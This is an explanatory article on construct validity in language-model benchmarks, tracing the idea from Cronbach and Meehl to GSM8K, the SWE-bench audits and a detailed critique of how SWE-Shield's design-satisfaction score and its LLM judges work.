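# Construct validity in LLM benchmarks that measure abstract qualities by proxy

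## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure an abstract quality?

A benchmark for large language models is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks are named after a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, honesty or good software design. Social scientists call a theoretical quality of this kind a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. A benchmark scores something observable in place of the construct, called a proxy. Operationalisation is the choice of tasks, rules and scoring that turns a construct into a proxy.

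*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) introduces SWE-Shield, a benchmark that scores "design satisfaction" in AI-written code changes. As a proxy, it uses a language model to check whether changes comply with project-specific rules drawn from programmers' past discussions. A change could comply with every rule and still be badly designed, or break one for a good reason. Interpreting the score as a measure of design satisfaction therefore requires justification. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the quality it is meant to measure.

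### The chain from construct to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a chain that starts from a phenomenon, the paper's term for the construct. A task should call on that phenomenon, a metric turns performance on the task into a number, and the benchmark's developers use the number to make a claim about the phenomenon. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems (Cobbe et al., 2021).

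The construct in GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve word problems. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports 1,319 of them in the test set, and *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that each should take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. For example, a problem might ask how much a baker earns by selling 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars each. The metric is exact match, so the model gets the point only if its final answer is 54. The claim, made by Cobbe and colleagues, is that the problems are "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models".

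A final answer such as 54 doesn't show how the model arrived at it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 92.0% on GSM8K. Treating that score as a measure of reasoning requires much more justification than treating it as a measure of performance on grade-school word problems. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) compares the score with work on GSM-Symbolic, a set of systematically altered GSM8K problems on which strong performance can degrade, and concludes that at least some established benchmarks lack sufficient construct validity. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but doubt the inference from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The two conclusions hardly conflict, because they concern different claims.

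### Where the idea came from

Psychologists faced this problem first. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. The answer was easy for some tests. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks only needs the score to predict good work, and can check whether it does. Personality tests couldn't be checked this way, because no single outcome is the definitive sign of a trait such as anxiety. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for these cases, and two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, worked out what it involved in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

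On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in what they called a nomological network, a set of stated relations that link it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers use the network to predict how scores should behave, then check whether they do. Suppose that scores on some test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could just as well measure academic ambition. Now suppose that X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results count against the ambition reading and give some support to the anxiety reading.

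Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made this idea central to validity theory. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. He also combined the older types of validity and the social consequences of testing into a single judgement about what a score means. On this view, nobody can answer "Is GSM8K valid?" without first knowing what someone wants to conclude from it. Philosophical accounts of what validity consists in still differ, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares them.

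### Reliable scores that mislead

Reliability is the consistency of a score. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. If a model takes GSM8K twice and gets nearly the same total, the score is reliable, but it may still be useless as a measure of reasoning, because a model that had memorised the answer key would also get the same total every time.

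Models may have memorised some GSM8K problems. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small models for contamination, the leaking of benchmark material into a model's training data. The test flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of the GSM8K problems it examined, depending on the model. It flagged none in a version that kept the wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators, so that the resulting text could not have been in the training data. This is strong evidence of a partial leak, but the control is imperfect because redefining the operators also makes the text stranger.

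Messick distinguished two ways a score can fail to support its interpretation. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the assessment is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. Freiesleben points out that psychologists count sequence continuation, syllogisms and multi-step planning as parts of reasoning. A "reasoning" test made up of arithmetic word problems therefore leaves out much of the construct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a benchmark can be reliable, producing the same score when repeated, while systematically leaving out part of what it should measure.

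Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. A science test written in difficult prose lowers the marks of poor readers who know the science, and a reading test that uses a famous passage raises the marks of pupils who already know it. Benchmark problems that leak into training data similarly raise the scores of models trained on them.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how one defines the construct, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. GSM8K has the same ambiguity, because Cobbe and colleagues attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning. Benchmark designers must likewise decide whether conforming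 to one project's habits is part of good software design before anyone can say whether their scores contain irrelevant variance.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns how well a benchmark's items cover the quality it is meant to measure. In the classical procedure Cronbach and Meehl describe, researchers define the full set of relevant items and then sample from it systematically. A benchmark built from whatever data was readily available has little evidence of this kind, however many items it contains.

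Criterion evidence shows that scores agree with an independent outcome that people care about, such as a software project's decision to accept a code change. But *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports research from 2025 in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict performance on real clinical records. The criterion can also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl imagined checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who had called an easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The criterion is then no better founded than the test, and a low correlation does not show which of them is at fault.

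Convergent evidence is a correlation between a benchmark's scores and other measures of the same construct. If MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and the much harder FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should also do so on the other. Such a correlation is weaker support than it looks, because strong models tend to do well on all benchmarks, as *Gold vs. Translation* warns. Almost any two benchmarks will therefore correlate to some extent.

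A benchmark also needs discriminant evidence, meaning that its scores should correlate less with measures of different constructs than with measures of the same one. The classic failure is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936 and Campbell and Fiske later re-examined. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, yet its sense of humour subtest correlated .48 with a comprehension subtest from a test of general mental alertness. The data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate construct.

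Both kinds of evidence allow a rough estimate of validity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is not part of creativity, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 36%, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. Few language model benchmarks come with enough evidence for even an estimate this wide.

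In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning on a large scale, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how the benchmarks ranked them. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported benchmark of social bias, resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks, with average correlations that differed by 0.15. This may be because bad reasoning, as well as prejudice, can lead a model to the wrong answer. For example, one item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct reply is that the question can't be answered, but a model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

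Desai and colleagues also tested what best predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models alike, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether both or neither used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, had a coefficient of 0.526, while sharing a construct had a coefficient of about zero (−0.058). When they divided the formats more finely, the construct did matter, but only half as much as the format. The analysis does not correct for general model ability, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, and it cannot show that any particular judge is wrong. It does mean that two judge-scored benchmarks may agree because of how they are scored.

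### How a code change gets accepted

The software benchmarks take their material from open-source projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. A project keeps its code and the code's history in a repository. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. A contributor then writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and submits it in a pull request, which asks the project to merge the patch into its official version. In code review, the maintainers, who are responsible for the project, read the patch and comment on it, sometimes over many rounds. The project's test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and check the results, shows whether the patch works and whether it has broken anything else. In these benchmarks, the reference patch, or gold patch, is the human-written change that the maintainers merged.

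Passing the tests does not guarantee a merge. *SWE-Gate* (2026) observes that maintainers frequently ask for more during review, such as compatibility with older code. Yu and colleagues give the example of a project where certain methods must pass errors up to the code that called them instead of handling them. Maintainers may reject a patch that ignores this convention even if it passes every test.

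### SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench (2023) builds its problems from this history. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the set-up. Each problem pairs a resolved issue from one of 12 Python repositories with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should still pass afterward. The model solves the problem only if every test passes. In the terms of the chain, the construct is something like the ability to resolve real software issues, and the metric is a pass rate.

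Some of the original tests rejected correct patches, and some issue descriptions were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Verified has fewer of these flaws, but it underrepresents software engineering in general. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half the problems come from one project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes. The reviewing engineers estimated that about nine in ten of the problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

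It also contained plenty of irrelevant variance. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests were too strict. In one problem the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for functionality that the issue never mentioned. About 82 of the audited problems were flawed, which is at least 16% of the full set, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier.

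Leaks, by contrast, raised scores. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the issue text for some problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, uses the same method with longer and more realistic tasks. The software company Tessl puts the total at 1,865. OpenAI reported that leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on July 8, 2026, after an audit found roughly 30% of the public tasks broken.

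Yu and colleagues published SWE-Shield in April 2026, between the two audits, and took its issues from both Verified and Pro. Its design scores come from a separate check against the rules, so the faulty tests don't affect them, but they do affect any comparison between those scores and pass rates. Contamination could affect the design scores too, because a model that has memorized a gold patch has also memorized a design that reviewers approved.

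## How is "design satisfaction" turned into a score?

### A fix that passed its tests

Yu and colleagues introduce SWE-Shield with an issue from Django, a web framework that can generate forms from a site's database. A developer can restrict the options a form offers, for instance by limiting a drop-down list of editors to users who belong to certain groups. Wesseling reported in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, a ticket on the project's tracker, that such a list could show the same option more than once. The database returns one row for every match, so a user who belongs to two of the groups appears twice.

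The first patch, Django's *limit_ForeignKey.patch*, changed one line of the framework to call `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop duplicate rows. Django's developers merged the fix but later reverted it, because a database finds duplicates by comparing rows, and some databases cannot compare every type of data. In *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields*, a user called urandom reported that PostgreSQL stopped with an error if the table had a column of its `point` type. Another developer found a similar failure in Oracle's database with columns that hold long texts.

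The ticket then stayed open for about ten years. One contributor removed the duplicates in Python after the database had returned them, but a maintainer disliked looping over all the results. In the pull request that settled the matter, reviewers compared `distinct()`, the Python method `dict.fromkeys()`, and `Exists()`. They chose `Exists()`, which has the database check whether each user has at least one match and so never produces duplicates. However, Achtemichuk (2021) reported in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield* that the new query took 26 seconds on a table of 3.4 million users in MySQL 5.7. A maintainer closed the report because he couldn't reproduce the problem in MySQL 8.

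Yu and colleagues gave the original issue to Live-SWE-agent, an agent (a program that lets a language model edit and run code over many steps) using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its patch also used `distinct()` and passed every test that SWE-bench provides for the issue. They conclude that the project would not accept this patch, which is reasonable because the project had already reverted the same fix.

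The example is less clearly about design than they suggest. They write that `distinct()` failed to handle duplication correctly on PostgreSQL, but the tickets describe a query that crashes. A crash is a functional fault, and a test that used PostgreSQL and a `point` column could detect it. A maintainer asked why the later patch had no such test, and Wesseling answered that the failure was hard for him to test. According to Django's *Unit tests* documentation page, the test suite comes with settings only for SQLite, so a run with those settings would miss the fault. Yu and colleagues agree that better tests would help, but they don't think tests would solve the problem, because running code rarely captures other things reviewers care about, such as whether a patch reuses existing functions or keeps an interface consistent.

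### What a design constraint contains

SWE-Shield turns such considerations into design constraints. Yu and colleagues take their definition from an international standard for requirements engineering, in which a design constraint limits a designer's options by imposing "immovable boundaries and limits". In the benchmark itself, a constraint is a structured record. It starts with a description of a design problem and then lists one or more options for solving it. Each option has a suggested action with its rationale, a condition that states when the option applies, and snippets of reference code. The Django decision might look like this in the same format:

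- Problem: a filter on a form's options matches some records more than once.
- Option: check for a match with `Exists()` instead of removing duplicates with `distinct()`, because some databases cannot compare every type of column.
- Applicable condition: the filter follows a relation that can connect one record to several others.
- Reference code: the relevant lines before and after the change.

Other constraints are narrower. One from Django requires `lock()` to catch only `BlockingIOError`, because catching the broader error class `OSError` would break compatibility with older code.

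A record with several options and conditions is closer to advice ("in this situation, prefer this solution for these reasons") than to a fixed boundary. A good programmer may sometimes have reason to depart from such advice, but the scoring counts a departure as a violation.

Yu and colleagues include project-wide conventions, decisions that depend on context, trade-offs in particular scenarios, and concerns that affect many parts of a program, such as error handling. They exclude simple style rules and plain descriptions of functional bugs. Excluding style rules keeps trivial matters such as spacing from dominating the score, but it also removes part of what makes code easy for others to read. The line between style and design is also unclear. Yu and colleagues give the use of f-strings, a Python notation for inserting values into text, as an example of a design convention, though many programmers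 would call that a style rule.

The paper leaves a systematic classification of design constraints to future work. This weakens the content evidence for the benchmark, which covers whatever reviewers happened to discuss in its source pull requests.

### Choosing the issues

SWE-Shield also inherits the selection criteria of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. As Brand and Denain explain, Verified uses only merged pull requests that changed the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Engineers reviewing the problems then removed issues without a clear scope, though some might have been solvable with more context. A vague request often leaves a programmer more design decisions, so this filter probably removed some of the most relevant cases.

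The reference patches for the Verified issues that Yu and colleagues selected change 13 lines on average, and all but three of the 306 change fewer than 100. Patches this small can still involve an important design decision, as the one-line `distinct()` fix did, but they can hardly show whether a model would divide a large program into sensible parts. The patches from Pro are longer, averaging 198 lines with a maximum of 2,028, and *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that each change had to span several files. Its developers also had people check the task descriptions and add missing critical information, so an agent may receive requirements that a human contributor would have had to discover.

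Yu and colleagues ranked the repositories in both benchmarks by their number of issues and kept those with more than 40. This left 306 issues from two of Verified's twelve repositories, Django and the mathematics library SymPy, and 312 from four repositories in Pro. The cut-off alone doesn't seem to explain why only four Pro repositories remained, because *SWE-Bench Pro* reports 50 to 100 or more problems per repository. Across both benchmarks, the score measures compliance with the habits of six established projects, which may differ from what developers elsewhere regard as good design.

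### Turning review comments into rules

For each issue, Yu and colleagues took the pull request that resolved it and the 20 most similar pull requests from the same repository, measuring similarity by the titles and the paths of the changed files. They mention no cut-off date, so a constraint could come from a discussion after the reference patch. An agent might then lose credit for ignoring a convention that the project had not yet adopted.

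A program called DesignHunter extracts constraints from the review threads in these pull requests, so it misses design reasoning that was recorded only elsewhere. For example, Django's developers used their ticket tracker and a mailing list to work out why `distinct()` had failed, and DesignHunter would find that explanation only if someone repeated it in a code review.

DesignHunter first splits each thread into windows of six consecutive comments. A language model receives one window at a time, with the previous window as background, and extracts the design suggestions and the reasons for them. Its instructions limit it to problems that participants explicitly stated and exclude procedural requests such as "please rebase". The window size is a compromise, because the model might miss connections between comments in a smaller window and overlook relevant comments in a larger one. For example,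 if the second comment in a thread raises a worry about speed and the fifteenth explains it, the model never sees the two together, because the fifteenth falls in the window from 13 to 18, whose background covers only comments 7 to 12. A later step may connect them, but only if the model has extracted a suggestion from each.

DesignHunter next checks whether the contributor adopted each suggestion. A review thread usually begins with a comment on particular lines of code, so DesignHunter compares the first and final versions of the file and looks for changes that overlap with those lines. If there are any, a language model compares the old and new code, and labels the suggestion as adopted if the old code violates it and the new code satisfies it. If no change overlaps, DesignHunter treats the suggestion as not adopted, even if the contributor carried it out in another file. It keeps these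 suggestions too, as material for alternative options and the conditions attached to them.

The adoption check ties constraints to a change that reviewers brought about, which is better evidence than a comment alone. But it favours decisions that the contributor initially got wrong, since a good first draft gives reviewers nothing to correct. The language model also writes the applicable condition for an adopted suggestion during this check. The reviewers may never have stated when their advice applies, so the condition can be the model's generalisation from a single change.

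Many suggestions concern the same problem, and DesignHunter groups them by similarity. It converts the text of each suggestion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares these lists to get a semantic similarity. The description of the problem counts for 0.8 of this comparison and the suggested solution for 0.2. A structural similarity then reflects where the suggestions came from. It is 1.0 for the same thread, 0.7 for the same review and 0.3 for the same pull request, with small bonuses for the same file or a short interval between comments. The combined similarity is

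```
combined = 0.8 × semantic + 0.2 × structural
```

and DesignHunter groups suggestions only if the result is at least 0.6. Take two suggestions with a semantic similarity of 0.70. If they come from the same thread, their combined similarity is at least 0.76, and they can form a group. If they come from different pull requests and earn no bonus, it is 0.56, and they stay apart. Two reviewers who express the same principle in different words, years apart, may therefore produce two separate constraints.

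Finally, a language model works through the groups from smallest to largest. Each suggestion starts as a constraint with a single option. At each level, the model merges constraints that it judges to address the same underlying concern and keeps the rest separate. It must trace every option to an original suggestion, which guards against invented rules but doesn't ensure that a rule has wide support. A constraint that never merges with another may rest on one reviewer's opinion in one thread, and SWE-Shield gives it the same weight as a convention that reviewers have enforced dozens of times.

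This procedure yielded 10,885 constraints, 4,695 from the Verified repositories and 6,190 from the Pro repositories. Two experts, each with more than five years of professional experience, checked a random sample of 374 and accepted 90.4% as valid for code patching. Sampling error alone puts the figure for the whole set between roughly 87% and 93%. Cohen's kappa for the two experts was 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

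```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly describe values between 0.61 and 0.80 as substantial.

### Linking rules to issues

Most of the 10,885 constraints are irrelevant to any given issue, so Yu and colleagues used two methods, which they call channels, to find the relevant ones. Channel A uses the record of where each constraint came from, and links a constraint to an issue if the constraint draws on at least one suggestion from the pull request that resolved the issue. In the Django case, this would link the issue to any constraint that drew on the review in which the developers chose `Exists()`.

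Channel B looks for constraints from other pull requests. A language model describes the intentions behind the reference patch in several respects, such as performance, reliability and maintainability. The channel compares these descriptions with the text of each constraint and uses the closest match to measure relevance. It can therefore find a general convention that nobody mentioned when reviewing this patch, perhaps because the contributor already followed it.

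Both channels depend on the human solution, since Channel A uses the discussion of the reference patch and Channel B uses a description of its contents. If an agent solves the issue another way, its patch may raise design questions that neither channel is likely to capture. For example, the maintainer's objection to looping over all the results in Python matters a great deal for a patch that removes duplicates in Python, but has little to do with one that uses `Exists()`. If the benchmark contained no constraint about such loops for this issue, the objection could have no effect on the Python patch's score.

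The two channels produced 2,458 links. Two annotators independently reviewed each one, and a third settled disagreements. They kept a link only if it met two criteria. First, the constraint had to have explicit evidence and be specific enough to check against a code change. Second, it had to be relevant, meaning that either its condition was likely to hold for the issue or the code pattern it described matched what the reference patch modified.

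The annotators kept 1,787 links (73%), with a kappa of 0.78. If each of them accepted links at about that rate, they would have agreed on 60% by chance, and this kappa would mean they actually agreed on about 91%. Requiring constraints to be specific makes them easier to score, but it tends to exclude broad judgements such as "this makes the module harder to understand", which can be among a reviewer's most important objections.

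These checks strengthen the benchmark, especially because the annotators reviewed every link rather than a sample. However, Yu and colleagues give the annotators' years of experience but do not say whether any had worked on the six projects. Their stated experience is in Python, Java and C/C++, while some of the code from Pro is in Go. Two outsiders can agree that a rule looks relevant and still misjudge whether the project's maintainers would insist on it. Both checks also detect only constraints that should not be there. Nobody independently read a set of pull requests and listed the constraints that DesignHunter had missed, so there is no estimate of how much of the projects' design reasoning the benchmark covers.

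Yu and colleagues removed every issue that had no valid constraint left, which reduced the total to 495. They had selected 618 issues but report 648 at the linking stage, because the number from Pro changes from 312 to 342. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the final counts:

| Repository | Issues | Links | Links per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 182 | 590 | 3.2 |
| SymPy | 54 | 132 | 2.4 |
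| Ansible | 84 | 480 | 5.7 |
| Teleport | 73 | 331 | 4.5 |
| Flipt | 62 | 149 | 2.4 |
| Open Library | 40 | 105 | 2.6 |

Yu and colleagues usually call the 1,787 links "constraints", but one constraint can apply to several issues, so there may be fewer than 1,787 different constraints. The score also doesn't cover tasks where reviewers had no design objections on record, because issues without constraints were removed. Some of those tasks may have been the easiest to design well.

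### From labels to percentages

SWE-Shield scores an agent by checking its patch for each issue against every constraint linked to that issue. Three language models judge each pair of patch and constraint as Satisfied, Violated or Neutral, where Neutral means that the constraint does not apply to what the patch changed. The final label is Satisfied or Violated only if at least two judges choose it. Otherwise it is Neutral, so a Neutral label can also mean that the judges disagreed.

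In the formulas, p_i is the agent's patch for issue i, and c_ij is the j-th constraint linked to that issue. The value app(p_i, c_ij) is 1 if the constraint applies to the patch and 0 otherwise. For constraints that apply, sat(p_i, c_ij) is 1 if the patch complies and 0 otherwise. A_i is the set of constraints that apply, and N is the number of issues. The expression 1{...} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

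```
A_i = { j : app(p_i, c_ij) = 1 }

DSR = (1/N) × Σ_i 1{ A_i is not empty, and sat(p_i, c_ij) = 1 for every j in A_i }
DVR = (1/N) × Σ_i 1{ sat(p_i, c_ij) = 0 for at least one j in A_i }
DNR = (1/N) × Σ_i 1{ A_i is empty }
```

The design satisfaction rate (DSR) is the share of issues where at least one constraint applies and the patch satisfies every applicable constraint. The design violation rate (DVR) is the share where the patch violates at least one, and the design neutral rate (DNR) is the share where no constraint applies. Every issue falls into exactly one group, so the three rates add up to 100%. A patch that fails to fix the bug can still count towards DSR.

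### An invented issue with four constraints

Suppose that a web framework has a bug in its file uploads. If two users upload files with the same name at the same moment, one file overwrites the other. The benchmark links four constraints to the issue:

1. If a patch changes a storage method, the method should pass errors up to the code that called it.
2. If a patch builds a file path, it should use the project's existing helper function.
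3. If a patch adds a parameter to a public function, the parameter should have a default value that preserves the old behaviour.
4. If a patch locks a file, it should release the lock even when an error occurs.

Four agents each submit a patch, and the judges label them as follows:

| Patch | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Constraint 3 | Constraint 4 | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | DVR |
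| B | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | DVR |
| C | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Neutral | DSR |
| D | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | DNR |

Patch A locks the file and follows three of the constraints, but does not release the lock after an error. For this patch, A_i contains all four constraints. Since sat is 0 for the fourth, the condition for DSR fails and the patch counts as a violation. Patch B violates all four constraints and gets the same result.

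This strictness makes sense because a maintainer may hold back a patch over a single serious objection. Averaging over constraints would give Patch A 75%, and three minor successes would partly hide a lock that might block every later upload. But the rule is just as strict when the only violation is trivial. Reviewers distinguish between "please change this before we merge" and "I would have done this differently". SWE-Shield's formulas don't weight constraints by severity, so both kinds of objection can count equally once they become constraints.

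Patch C is the same as Patch A except that, instead of locking the file, it checks whether the name is free and picks another if it isn't. The fourth constraint no longer applies, so the patch moves from the violations to the satisfied group. If the new approach is sound, this is the right result, because the agent has avoided the problem with a simpler design. But two uploads could both check the same name before either has saved its file, and one would still overwrite the other. In that case the agent has improved its design score by leaving out a necessary safeguard, a mistake that the tests might catch but DSR would not.

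Patch D avoids the storage code by adding a random string to each file name before the upload begins, so none of the four constraints applies. This could be elegant, or it could leave users with file names they don't recognise. Either way, the patch has no violation but gets no credit in DSR, because N includes issues where no constraint applies. A patch that changed almost nothing would probably get the same label.

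A low DVR is therefore ambiguous, and so is a low DSR. Two agents could both have a DSR of 40%, while the first has a DVR of 40% and a DNR of 20%, and the second has a DVR of 20% and a DNR of 40%. Among the issues where some constraint applied, the first agent satisfied the constraints in 50% and the second in 67%. The second may be better at design, or its patches may have touched less of the relevant code. Whether a constraint applies depends on the patch, so the two agents weren't judged against quite the same constraints.

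DSR also depends on the number of constraints linked to each issue. If an agent has an 80% chance of satisfying each constraint, all the constraints apply, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of satisfying every constraint is 0.8², or 64%, with two constraints and 0.8⁶, or 26%, with six. Real constraints are neither independent nor always applicable, but having more of them still makes it harder to satisfy them all. Ansible has nearly six links per issue, while SymPy and Flipt have fewer than three, so an equally skilled agent could get a much lower DSR on Ansible. That difference may partly reflect harder design problems and partly reviewers who wrote more comments.

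## Can an AI judge tell whether a design rule was followed?

Tests check what code does, but many design rules concern how it is written. Suppose a project has a function that cleans up file names, and reviewers want contributors to use that function. One patch calls it, and another copies its code. Both patches return the same result for every input, so a test that compares results can't distinguish them. However, the second patch leaves the project with two copies of the code to maintain.

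A program could check a patch by examining its text instead of running it. Yu and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because programmers can implement the same design decision in different ways. Their example is a rule that calls for asynchronous code, which continues other work while it waits. A check that looks for one way of doing this would reject the others. They conclude that verification has to compare the meaning of the code with the meaning of the rule, and SWE-Shield uses LLM judges to do this.

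### How the judges vote

Each of SWE-Shield's three judges receives the issue, the options in one constraint, and the agent's patch. For each option, the judge first decides whether the option's condition fits the patch, then whether the patch adopts or contradicts the option. These decisions don't always settle whether the patch followed the constraint as a whole, because a constraint can list several options and a patch may follow one and contradict another.

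Satisfied and Violated each need two votes, so if the three judges all vote differently, the constraint becomes Neutral and is left out of the calculation. The patch still counts towards DSR if its other constraints are all Satisfied, even though one of the three judges saw a violation.

### Agreement among the judges

Yu and colleagues report that at least two of the three judges agree in 95.25% of cases, and they describe this as strong consistency. But three judges who picked labels at random would often agree too. Their votes could fall in 27 equally likely combinations, and all three judges differ in only 6 of them:

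```
P(all three differ)   = 6/27     = 22.2%
P(at least two agree) = 1 − 6/27 = 77.8%
```

The real judges' agreement is about 79% of the way from this chance level to perfect agreement. That figure is lower if the judges favour one label, because they would then agree more often by chance. For example, if each judge chose Satisfied 50% of the time, Violated 30% and Neutral 20%, chance alone would produce a majority in 82% of cases.

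The 95.25% also includes both unanimous votes and two-to-one splits. If every majority were unanimous, any two judges would agree in 95.25% of cases. If every majority were two-to-one, only one of the three pairs of judges would agree each time, and two judges would agree in 31.75% of cases on average, slightly less than chance. The actual rate is probably much closer to 95.25%, but the published figure doesn't establish that. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, for panels like this one.

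### Agreement with human experts

Yu and colleagues also had two experts assess the judges' verdicts on a sample of 318 of the 1,842 patches their agents had written. The verdicts were consistent with the human annotations in 80.8% of cases, or roughly 76% to 85% allowing for sampling error. This figure may be too high if the experts saw each verdict before forming their own view, as the description suggests. Ghimire and Damian (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, their study of project rules, where the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

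The paper gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.7934 alongside the 80.8%, and the two numbers don't fit together. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce. The formula for kappa can be rearranged so that p_e appears only once:

```
kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)
```

A larger p_e makes the last fraction larger and kappa smaller, so kappa is highest when chance agreement is lowest. If both raters use the three labels at rates a, b and c, chance agreement is a² + b² + c², which is smallest when each rate is one third:

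```
lowest p_e    = 3 × (1/3)² = 0.333
highest kappa = (0.808 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.71
```

The raters' rates could differ, but not by much if they agree on 80.8% of cases, and allowing for the largest possible difference raises the ceiling only to 0.72. Working backwards from the reported kappa gives the chance agreement it would require:

```
p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.808 − 0.7934) / (1 − 0.7934) = 0.07
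```

Two raters with similar labeling habits would need at least 15 labels to agree by chance so rarely. The same calculation gives a sensible result for *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects and a language model judges whether submissions broke explicit requirements. The model's accuracy against human reviewers was 0.852 and its kappa was 0.710, which implies chance agreement of 49%, about right for a yes-or-no question.

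The kappa of 0.7934 may therefore describe a different comparison. It could measure agreement between the two experts, which would mean they agreed on at least 86% of cases if they used three labels at similar rates. Alternatively, one figure could be calculated over patches and the other over constraints. Until Yu and colleagues clarify this, the 80.8% agreement supports a kappa of at most about 0.71 between the judges and the experts.

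That would still be a fair result. For Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related coefficient, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory research and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system goes into use. Yu and colleagues also reported a statistic that corrects for chance, while 26 of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed report none.

### From one label to a whole issue

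An issue counts towards DSR only if the patch satisfies every applicable constraint, so a single wrong label can change the result. SWE-Shield has 1,787 links for 495 issues, or about 3.6 constraints per issue. Suppose that every label has an 80.8% chance of being right and that errors are independent. The chance that all the labels for an average issue are right is then

```
0.808^3.6 = 0.46
```

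The result varies a good deal between projects:

| Repository | Constraints per issue | Chance that all labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| Ansible | 5.7 | 30% |
| Teleport | 4.5 | 38% |
| Django | 3.2 | 50% |
| Open Library | 2.6 | 57% |
| SymPy | 2.4 | 59% |
| Flipt | 2.4 | 60% |

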